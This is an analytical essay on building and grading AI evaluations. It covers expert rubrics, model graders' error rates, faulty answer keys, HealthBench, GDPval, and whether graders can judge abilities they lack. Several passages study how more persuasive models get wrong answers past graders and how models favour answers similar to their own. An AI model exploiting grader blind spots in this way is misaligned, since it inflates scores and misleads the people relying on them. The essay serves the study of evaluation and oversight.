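METR left every decision to the models. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide what to measure, choose tasks that represent it, write the answer key or rubric, get other people to check it, and work out what the score means. A language model can draft something plausible at each step. The case for using experts is that they know things about the work that the draft may leave out and that a layman would not notice were missing.

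### From the subject to the score

Someone who has been a junior associate in private equity, the business of buying and reselling companies, knows that much of the job is finding the figures for a deal. A layman testing whether a model can do that job might supply the figures and ask for a memo. GDPx, a test that SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, includes the search. In its finance example, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a fund buys about 62 per cent of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts among some 2,000 files. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of GDPx's tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

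GDPval, an older OpenAI test of professional work, puts the context in the prompt, and a model from 2025 already matched or beat professionals in nearly half of its comparisons. GDPx also has a different scoring rule and harder tasks, so the search for information explains only part of the gap. But Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tried shorter prompts that left out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse on those too. (The 14 startups that wrote GDPx's tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they have an interest in tests that models fail.)

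Experts can also tell whether a task is typical of a job. For GDPval, a reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that each task was representative and that a colleague could complete it with the files supplied. OpenAI's models also screened the tasks for simpler faults, such as missing files or a request that seemed to need only five minutes' work, but the experts could overrule the models.

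Writing the answer key or rubric requires knowing the details that separate a good answer from one that only looks good. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested them on projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. The top performer, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3 per cent of the tasks. Many of the faulty answers would have passed a rubric that listed only the obvious requirements. A model that overlooks a detail when doing the task may well overlook it again when drafting the rubric.

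Sometimes experts contribute knowledge of how reliable sources are. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* gives the example of a question about civilian casualties in an ongoing war. Most people can tell whether an answer is coherent, but fewer can tell whether it separates verified facts from provisional reports and from the claims of interested parties. Forum AI, which sells expert evaluations, also claims that its experts reason better than current AI systems about difficult political questions, but it offers no measurements to support this.

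After one expert writes a rubric, others can check it. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* contains 1,100 questions in finance and law, with rubrics by 182 professionals. A separate group of experts reviewed whether the criteria were clear and valid, and agreed 93.9 per cent of the time. When two experts judged whether an answer met a criterion, they agreed 79.6 per cent of the time, and a small OpenAI model, o4-mini, agreed with experts 80.2 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures something different from the other two, but it suggests that the professionals agreed more easily on what an answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contained it, and that a model could judge answers about as well as they could.

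The last step is to interpret the score. Willison (2025) quotes a test for this from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. If a skilled human judge finds system A significantly better than system B, the evaluation should give A a significantly higher score, and if the judge finds them similar, their scores should be similar. If the scores don't match the judge's view, the designers should change the evaluation. Ng's test uses expert judgement as the standard for the evaluation, so it works only while the judge can tell which system is better.

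### The inverted bitter lesson

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) reverse Sutton's argument in *The bitter lesson of LLM evals*, claiming that reliable evaluation of language models comes from "scaling care" rather than scaling compute. A team improves a product by changing it and checking whether the change helped, so its progress depends on reliable evaluation. They argue that a powerful model with a general instruction to grade answers cannot provide this, partly because small changes in the instruction's wording can change its grades.

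A grader may also confuse faithfulness to a source with usefulness. Suppose a tenant asks what the penalties are for a missed payment, and the system replies that clause 4.2 of the lease deals with missed payments. A grader told to check facts might give this reply full marks because it is faithful to the lease, even though it is useless to the tenant.

The three work at Baseten, a company that runs and trains AI models for other businesses. They recommend the following process:

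1. Engineers spend one to four weeks with the client's experts to learn what they mean by quality.
2. The most important expert marks a range of real outputs as pass or fail and writes a critique explaining each verdict.
3. The engineers turn this judgement into narrow checks. One small model checks whether the source supports the first claim in an answer, another checks the second claim, and a third checks the tone.
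4. Several graders vote on each check, and a program combines the results into a weighted score.

The second step follows a method that Hamel Husain, in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, calls critique shadowing. Husain, who says he has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, dislikes scales from 1 to 5 because nobody knows what separates a 3 from a 4. In one of his examples, a user says they need to cancel a flight, and the assistant cancels it immediately. Husain's sample verdict is a pass because the user got what they asked for, but he notes in the critique that the assistant should have asked for confirmation first. An airline's head of customer service might well fail the same answer. With only pass or fail available, the expert has to decide which consideration matters more and can't avoid the decision by giving a 3.

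Once the expert's critiques are detailed enough for a new employee to understand, the developer adds them to a model grader's instructions as examples. The developer then compares the grader's verdicts with the expert's and revises the instructions until the verdicts agree well enough.

Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until he stops seeing new kinds of failure. A failure that occurs in 5 per cent of conversations has a 79 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 30 random conversations, and one that occurs in 2 per cent has a 45 per cent chance. Thirty examples are enough to find common failures but will miss many of the rare ones, which in medicine or law may be the ones that matter.

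Baseten sells the process its employees recommend, and their essay does not measure it against any alternative. Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments support part of the argument, since training worked much better when the grader had physicians' rubrics than when it had no guidance. But rubrics a model wrote from reference answers worked at least as well, so experts do not always have to write the criteria themselves.

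The evidence for narrow checks is weaker. If a grader is right on each of 10 independent checks 95 per cent of the time, it gets all 10 right only about 60 per cent of the time. Voting cannot correct a mistake that the graders share. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, one overall mark worked better than a sum of marks for separate criteria. Splitting up the task does guarantee that graders evaluate every criterion, as O'Neill and colleagues claim, but the graders can still evaluate a criterion wrongly.

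The process also uses a lot of computation, since several models vote on each of many checks. The expert decides what counts as a good answer, and the models apply that decision thousands of times. This is compatible with Sutton's lesson, which takes the goal as given. The essay's example of a generic grader is GPT-4, and newer models are probably more consistent. But somebody would still have to tell even a perfectly consistent grader that a particular law firm wants every penalty quoted in full.

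Husain prefers to rely on one expert. Willison (2024) explains in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results* that this keeps the verdicts consistent. Relying on one expert makes sense for a company whose product has to satisfy one legal department. It is riskier for a public benchmark, because a grader that perfectly copies one lawyer also copies that lawyer's quirks.

### Two sets of standards for evaluations

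In *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei, who has built several evaluations, calls an evaluation successful if breakthrough papers report it and the field trusts it. Unsuccessful ones usually have at least one of these faults: too few questions, mistakes in the answers or the grading, too many different scores, too much work to run, a task nobody finds meaningful, or questions that become too easy too soon.

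Wei recommends at least 1,000 questions. If a model gets about half of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/n), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 3.4 for 220. Experts' time is expensive, so tests that rely on it tend to be small. A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between a thousand adequate questions and two hundred excellent ones. Having models write the questions makes the first option cheap, but Wei finds such questions finicky. He thinks they can be useful for quick experiments but would not risk using them in a benchmark meant to last.

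Some of his criteria concern popularity more than accuracy. He once made a benchmark of diseased-tissue images that did not catch on outside medical imaging and received 40 citations. He still advises people who build specialist tests to measure what experts in the field value and to accept a small audience.

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, wants safety evaluations to measure something that scientists can study rigorously, give useful information about both weaker and stronger models, concern abilities that clearly worry people, and prompt a useful response. He often sees proposals that meet none of these criteria, though he offers this as a concern and not a firm conclusion.

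Ngo's doubts about rigour are the most relevant to expert judgement. A laboratory can test some of a model's abilities directly, but the model's effect on science or the economy also depends on how people use it and how society reacts. Ngo thinks that predictions of such effects from tests on the model alone will often be worthless. An expert in the subject being tested cannot remove this uncertainty, because it concerns what happens outside the test.

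Ngo also wants tests to be simple enough for outsiders to see that the designers could not have arranged the result they wanted. Every arbitrary choice gives the designers another chance to arrange it. By this standard, the detail that experts add can be a weakness, since somebody has to choose a weight for every criterion in a rubric. Designers can reduce the problem by fixing the criteria before testing any models and publishing them, but a complicated rubric will still be harder for outsiders to check than a count of correct answers.

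The wording of the prompt is another arbitrary choice. Apollo Research's *We need a science of evals* describes current evaluation as more art than science, and cites evidence that small changes in how a question is presented can shift accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A poor result may therefore mean either that the model lacks an ability or that nobody has found the right prompt. Telling the two apart takes expertise in language models that a physician or lawyer may not have.

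### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench is one of the largest evaluations that experts have built. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped make it. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about 10 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes one expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending the user to emergency care when necessary, and is worth positive or negative points. GPT-4.1 judges which criteria an answer meets, and the score is roughly the points earned divided by the points available.

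OpenAI checked this grader against doctors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 answers, using 34 criteria that apply to many different conversations. GPT-4.1 achieved a macro-F1 of 0.709 out of 1, a score that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), the grader matched or exceeded the average physician in five of seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third.

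However, OpenAI checked the grader on only those 34 shared criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-written medical summaries, and 85 per cent of the criteria it applied were specific to a single conversation. The grader may be more or less accurate on these than on the shared criteria.

Doctors also disagree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, two physicians independently judged whether answers met 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for lucky agreement:

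κ = (p − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p is the observed agreement and p_c is the agreement expected by chance. The study reports κ = 0.512, which implies that the doctors would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Their scores for a whole answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1.

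That is a large disagreement about one answer, but much of it may average out over a whole benchmark. If the differences were independent, averaging over 525 answers would shrink them by a factor of √525, or about 23, to roughly 1 point out of 100. A doctor who is consistently stricter than a colleague would cause a larger gap, because that difference does not average out. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared 82,500 decisions by two groups of Chinese physicians, one mostly junior and one mostly senior, and also found substantial but uneven agreement.

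HealthBench Professional is a newer set of 525 questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the scores are adjusted for length, because the length of an answer can influence automated grading. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) gives the results from when GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's leading model, and *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI) adds those from September 2026.

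| Who or what answered | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| Physicians, with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |

OpenAI built the test, ran it on its own models and its rivals', and used GPT-5.4 to grade at least the Claude results, so independent results would be more convincing. Still, the physicians' lower score is surprising, because physicians also developed the rubrics. About a third of the cases came from doctors looking for weaknesses in models, which if anything should have favoured the human answers. A doctor replying to a colleague may leave out points the colleague already knows, but an answer earns rubric credit only for what it states. If so, part of the models' lead comes from more complete answers rather than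 better medical judgement.

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for relying on people. HealthBench's rubrics do not explain why one point is worth more than another, different doctors may apply different standards, and nothing formally links the criteria to medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, so readers can trace each criterion to its source. This would make grading more consistent, and it saves physicians from rewriting the same advice. But experts wrote the guidelines, and a question that no guideline covers would still need a doctor.

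### GDPval and its professionals

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Its designers recruited at least five professionals per occupation, with an average of 14 years' experience, and accepted fewer than 10 per cent of applicants. These professionals turned real work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, often some files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or a legal document. Human reviewers checked each task an average of five times.

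The 220 tasks that OpenAI published have no answer key in the usual sense, so other professionals compared the model's work with the human expert's, without labels, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each model produced three versions for each task, and three people graded each version, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A professional took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. If every comparison took that long, testing one model would cost about $170,000.

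Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. OpenAI later reported about 74 per cent for the best updated model. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks more recent models by Elo rating. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a 9-point lead means winning about 51 per cent of the time, so the three are practically level.

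Since expert grading is so expensive, OpenAI also built a grader based on GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that it receives the request, the files, two pieces of work and a rubric, and chooses the better one. To measure agreement, they score each verdict as 1 if the model's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. Two verdicts H and A then have an agreement of

1 − |H − A|

so a win and a tie agree by half. Their results can be set beside those from the other two benchmarks, though the HealthBench figures are F1 scores and not percentages of agreement.

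| Evaluation | What the graders decided | Two experts | Model and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Professional Reasoning Benchmark | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| HealthBench (52 cases, checked by *JHealthBench-L*) | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 0.728 | 0.667 to 0.674 |

On GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the model grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Two graders who chose winners by flipping a coin would agree half the time, so the model grader beat chance by 16 points and the experts by 21. The grader also agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own answers higher. This made it least reliable on the models that OpenAI most needed to measure. GDPval still recommends human experts and describes the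 automated grader as an incomplete substitute.

Experts can also judge how serious a model's losses are, which a win rate doesn't measure. A second group of professionals reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. They judged about 23 per cent of it better than the human's, which fits the general level of disagreement. They most often rated the rest acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3 per cent of the losing work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

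The speed figures need similar care. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* relays OpenAI's claim that models completed the tasks about 100 times faster than professionals. GPT-5's own figure was 90 times. But somebody has to check its work and redo it when it is not good enough. A professional needed 404 minutes per task on average and GPT-5 needed about 4.5. If a professional spends 109 minutes checking the result and starts again in the 61 per cent of cases where GPT-5 did not win, the average time is

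4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times faster than doing the task without the model. Much of the loss comes from checking, so a better model would help more if it also made mistakes easier to find.

### Errors in the answer key

Experts make mistakes too, sometimes many. Software developers screened the 500 bug-fixing problems in SWE-bench Verified, but when OpenAI audited 138 of them in 2026, it concluded that at least 59.4 per cent of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI chose the 138 because models often failed them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but it would be at least 16 per cent even if the other 362 problems were all sound.

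OpenAI also estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, are flawed. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis checked another popular coding benchmark and flagged nearly half of the tasks as broken. FrontierMath's problems came from professional mathematicians, but Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 per cent of them when it corrected its benchmark in June 2026.

OpenAI used the models' failures on SWE-bench Verified to decide where to look for flaws in the benchmark. Wei had seen the same thing with Natural Questions, a set of factual questions he used for a long time. Once he was working with GPT-4, an answer marked wrong was more likely to mean that the answer key was wrong, so he stopped using the set.

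This follows from simple arithmetic. Let k be the share of questions with a wrong key and e the share the model gets wrong, and suppose that the two kinds of error are independent. When exactly one of them is wrong, the probability that it is the key is

k(1 − e) / [k(1 − e) + e(1 − k)]

The table applies this to a test with 10,000 questions, 5 per cent of which have a wrong key.

| Questions the model gets wrong | Only the key is wrong | Only the model is wrong | Chance that the key is at fault |
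|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 2% | 490 | 190 | 72% |

When a model's error rate falls below the answer key's, most disagreements between them are errors in the key. With the weakest model, an expert would have to review 2,300 disagreements to find 400 errors in the key, but with the strongest, the expert would find 490 by reviewing only 680. Better models therefore make experts much more efficient at correcting a test, and they also make the corrections more important. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time would score only about 93 per cent on the uncorrected test. A perfect model would score 95 per cent, so a model that scored 99 would be giving many of the key's wrong answers.

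The method misses errors that the model and the key share. If a mathematician and a model both rely on the same false theorem, their answers will agree and nobody will check them. It also misses coding tests that are too lenient, because faulty solutions pass them. OpenAI's audit had this limitation, since it concentrated on problems that models had failed. To catch these errors, somebody has to check a random sample of the answers that passed. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 of them, the error rate among passing answers is probably below 1 per cent, provided the reviewer can recognise an error.

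## When judging an answer takes the ability being tested

Reviewers can find the errors in a test only if they can recognise a wrong answer. Many people can do this for a sum or a bug fix. But to test a model's research judgement, strategic planning or philosophical reasoning, someone has to recognise good work in those areas, and that may take most of the skill the test is meant to measure.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) that money cannot buy expertise when the buyer cannot distinguish experts from pretenders. His example is Louis XV of France, who was one of the richest people in the world when he died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a farmer protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, a milder disease. The king could have paid any price for this knowledge, but many people were offering remedies and he couldn't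 tell which one worked. Similarly, a laboratory with plenty of compute can generate a thousand research plans overnight, but it still has to pick out the good ones.

The king's doctors could have run a trial, but philosophy has no obvious equivalent. In a discussion with Byrnes about AI systems that reason like people, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, observed that we don't yet understand what makes philosophical reasoning correct or what philosophical competence consists of, so it is unclear how to study them in people or in AI. An examiner can mark a logical slip in a philosophy essay, but two good examiners may disagree about whether the argument succeeds, and no later event will settle it.

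### How a score can rise without any improvement

Suppose a model grader passes 90 per cent of right answers and 25 per cent of wrong ones. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time then scores

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.445

Epidemiologists have long used a formula to correct for the errors of a diagnostic test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model graders. Let p be the share of answers the grader passes, q₁ the share of right answers it passes, and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. The true share of right answers is

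θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.445 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.195 / 0.65 = 0.30, which is correct.

However, the formula needs the grader's error rates, and to find them, someone has to label a sample of answers as right or wrong. This is manageable when official answers exist. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against the official answers and relevant documents. They agreed closely without specialist legal training. The model grader had passed 62.1 per cent of the answers, while the researchers passed 72 per cent. Based on the published figures, the grader passed about 85 per cent of right answers and 3 per cent of wrong ones. It was too strict, tending to reject correct answers that were not specific enough.

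A research plan has no official answer to check it against, so the labels used to test a grader have to come from a better judge. If that judge also makes mistakes, measuring them requires an even better one. This regress ends only when people accept some judge's verdicts without checking them, or when something other than judgement, such as a proof or an experiment, settles the question.

Even good labels go out of date, because the grader's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. Suppose a new model is right 30 per cent of the time, like the old one, but writes more convincingly, so the grader passes 40 per cent of its wrong answers. Its score rises to 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.55. A developer who corrects this score with the old error rates will still overestimate how often the new model is right.

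| Model | Truly right | Wrong answers passed | Score | Score after correction with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 25% | 44.5% | 30% |
| New model, equally able | 30% | 40% | 55% | 46% |
| New model, less able | 20% | 40% | 50% | 38% |
| New model, much less able | 9% | 40% | 44.5% | 30% |

A persuasive model that is right 9 per cent of the time would get the same score as a plainer one that is right 30 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several models can bias a comparison or even reverse it. The remedy is to have an expert label a fresh sample for each new model.

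Developers would like to use a few expert labels and many cheap verdicts from a grader. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without a grader still needs at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the grader produces. In the paper's experiments, the savings were smaller than this. Halving the number of expert labels is worthwhile, but more compute cannot raise this limit on the savings if the grader's accuracy stays the same.

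### Whether graders fail on problems they cannot solve

The persuasive model in the table was invented, but there is evidence that stronger models do make errors that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then grade one another's solutions. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not show them to the graders. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17 per cent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

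The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made obvious mistakes. The stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, which produced a tidy solution with a wrong answer.

When the share of errors a grader catches can vary from 17 to 68 per cent depending on the model, a score is nearly meaningless. Even if the grader passes every right answer, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time would score 52 per cent if the grader caught 68 per cent of its errors, as with Llama, and 88 per cent if it caught only 17 per cent, as with Qwen3. In the second case, doubling the model's true accuracy to 60 per cent would raise its score only to 93 per cent.

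Graders also rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they were grading. On hard problems in mathematics and other subjects, 39 per cent of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the grader's own solution. Better problem solvers were usually better graders, and on problems of medium difficulty the relation was nearly linear. On hard mathematics problems, grading accuracy levelled off at about 65 per cent, where chance is 50. When the solutions came from the strongest models, using GPT-4o as the grader improved answer selection little more than using a 7-billion-parameter model.

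*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sets a task that seems easier, picking the better of two answers. Each of its 350 pairs has one right and one wrong answer by GPT-4o to the same question. A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if its two verdicts together favour the right answer. As a judge, GPT-4o scored 50.9 per cent with a simple instruction and 56.6 per cent when it first wrote its own answer.

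Tan and colleagues describe this as barely better than guessing, which is a little harsh. A judge that flipped a coin each time would choose correctly in both orders only 25 per cent of the time. A judge that consistently preferred one answer for irrelevant reasons would score 50 per cent.

They also asked models to solve the questions themselves.

| Model | Solves, all subjects | Judges, all subjects | Solves / judges, mathematics | Solves / judges, coding |
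|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% |

Overall, a model's ability to judge closely matched its ability to solve, but every model was better at judging mathematics than at doing it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. The result for code is surprising because people often give code as an example of something easy to check. Running tests makes it easy, but a judge that only reads the code has to work out what it would do.

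These are old models, and judges have improved. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6 per cent when it reasoned briefly and 80.9 per cent when it reasoned at length, so extra compute clearly helped. But o3-mini was judging an older model's errors. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged pairs it had written itself, its score fell from 64.3 to 44.8 per cent. A developer evaluating the newest model usually has only judges of about the same ability.

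A flawed grader can still be useful for ranking. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that when LLM graders were given an incorrect worked solution, their marks became much less accurate, but their ranking of the answers stayed fairly close to the human one. Gemini's rank correlation with human markers was 0.845 with no solution and 0.744 with the incorrect one. Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task, so it may tolerate such errors better than a safety test that has to establish whether a model is good enough.

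Legal judgement has fewer agreed answers than school physics. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an attempt to use models to take and mark the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The model's marks differed substantially from the examining committee's.

### Errors that graders share

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that adding graders, like taking more votes from one grader, cannot remove an error they share. Suppose each of three graders passes 25 per cent of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will pass the same wrong answer only 1.6 per cent of the time. But if 10 per cent of wrong answers contain an error that none of them can see, and the rest of their mistakes are independent, all three will pass a wrong answer 10.4 per cent of the time. Adding more graders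 who miss the same error will not bring this below 10 per cent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are. Its measure corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models resemble one another in being right. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B.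 On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent.

A developer can choose judges from other companies, but this may become less effective over time. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, pairing only those from different developers, and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They studied multiple-choice answers from models that are now old, and nobody has established why the mistakes converge. If the trend has continued, a panel of the best models will catch fewer errors than its size suggests, particularly errors that people also find hard to see.

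### Research judged by people who had already done it

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found judges who undoubtedly had the relevant expertise. They approached researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published them. They then gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. It could search the web but could not find the answer there. Two sets of authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

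They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, poorly designed tests. One agent tried a few ways to detect that a model's data had changed, failed, and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failings.

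The agents could also ask for reviews from other AI systems. Over 15 rounds of revision, a separate copy of the model never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews contained many of the experts' objections. But it listed the fatal objections alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

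The harsh reviews could mean that models are already better at recognising good research than at doing it. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable reviewer could serve as a reward and bring quick progress through reinforcement learning. But they cannot tell whether this reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. To find out, they would also need to test it on good papers, which experts would have to identify.

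The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. With only two papers, the study is weak evidence about research in general, and stronger models have appeared since. Anonymous peer review would remove some of the bias but is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also announce only the successes, the problem Tao saw in mathematics. If a mediocre paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, 20 such papers have an 88 per cent chance that at least one will be accepted.

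The Kirgis design took days of expert time for each paper, so it would be hard to apply to everything a laboratory does. For its index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", Anthropic needs a judge that takes less expert time. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, and that its own models had made the ratings. The rise may well be real, but the index would also have reached about 26 per cent if the true share had stayed at 1 per cent and the raters had begun to misclassify a quarter of the other work. To rule that out, people would have to check a sample of the ratings from both months.

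### Answers that are easier to check than to find

The regress does not arise when checking an answer takes much less skill than finding it. Suppose a salesman wants to start from home, visit 19 other towns once each and return, but roads join only some pairs of towns. He may have to search about 60 million billion possible routes to find one that works. To check a given route, he only has to confirm that its 20 roads exist. Computer scientists call such a route a Hamiltonian cycle. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this problem to test small models, and proves that a model can learn to recognise right answers without learning to produce them.

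This difference in difficulty is the generator-verifier gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. The first is computational, as with the salesman's route. The second is factual, as when someone recognises a name they could not recall. The third is aesthetic, as when someone can tell that a poem is good but could not have written it. Researchers can measure the first two against known answers but have no objective way to measure the third.

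Tan and colleagues' results suggest that training can widen the gap between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3 per cent on JudgeBench when judging answers by GPT-4o, a far stronger model, while the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9 per cent. The reward model learned from examples that somebody else had labelled, as did the trained verifiers DeepSeek used for proofs.

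Research judgement seems to combine all these kinds of gap. Noticing that a sample is too small is easier than designing a good experiment. But a reader can't work out whether a question was worth asking from a list of checks like the salesman's 20 roads, and a reader who can't judge this lacks much of what makes a good researcher.

Formal proof avoids the regress most completely. A program can check a proof written in Lean, even if the author is far cleverer than the reader. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need about 14 years to check all 722 by hand.

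Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript's title. A careless translation might define a set of numbers with contradictory properties. The set would be empty, so any claim about all of its members would be true but worthless. Lean also cannot show that a theorem is interesting or evaluate a business plan.

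People can judge strategy by waiting for the results, though philosophy rarely produces any to wait for. Louis XV could have learned which remedies worked without understanding immunity, by counting who survived. But results are noisy. To tell reliably that an adviser's decisions succeed 60 per cent of the time rather than 50, a company would need to see the results of roughly 150 to 200 decisions. If it makes ten major decisions a year, that takes 15 to 20 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. As with elections, more compute does not shorten the wait.

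### Helping a weaker judge

People can sometimes verify an ability they lack. For example, a red ball and a green ball may look identical to a colour-blind person whose friend claims to see a difference. To test the claim, the colour-blind person can hide the balls, flip a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask the friend whether they have changed places. A friend who was guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

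The colour-blind person can check their friend's answers without seeing the colours because they know whether they swapped the balls. A laboratory could do something similar by asking a model to predict which of two unpublished experiments succeeded. This would test one part of research judgement without requiring the examiner to be good at it. But good predictions would not prove that the model can choose a worthwhile question, just as the friend's answers do not prove which ball is red.

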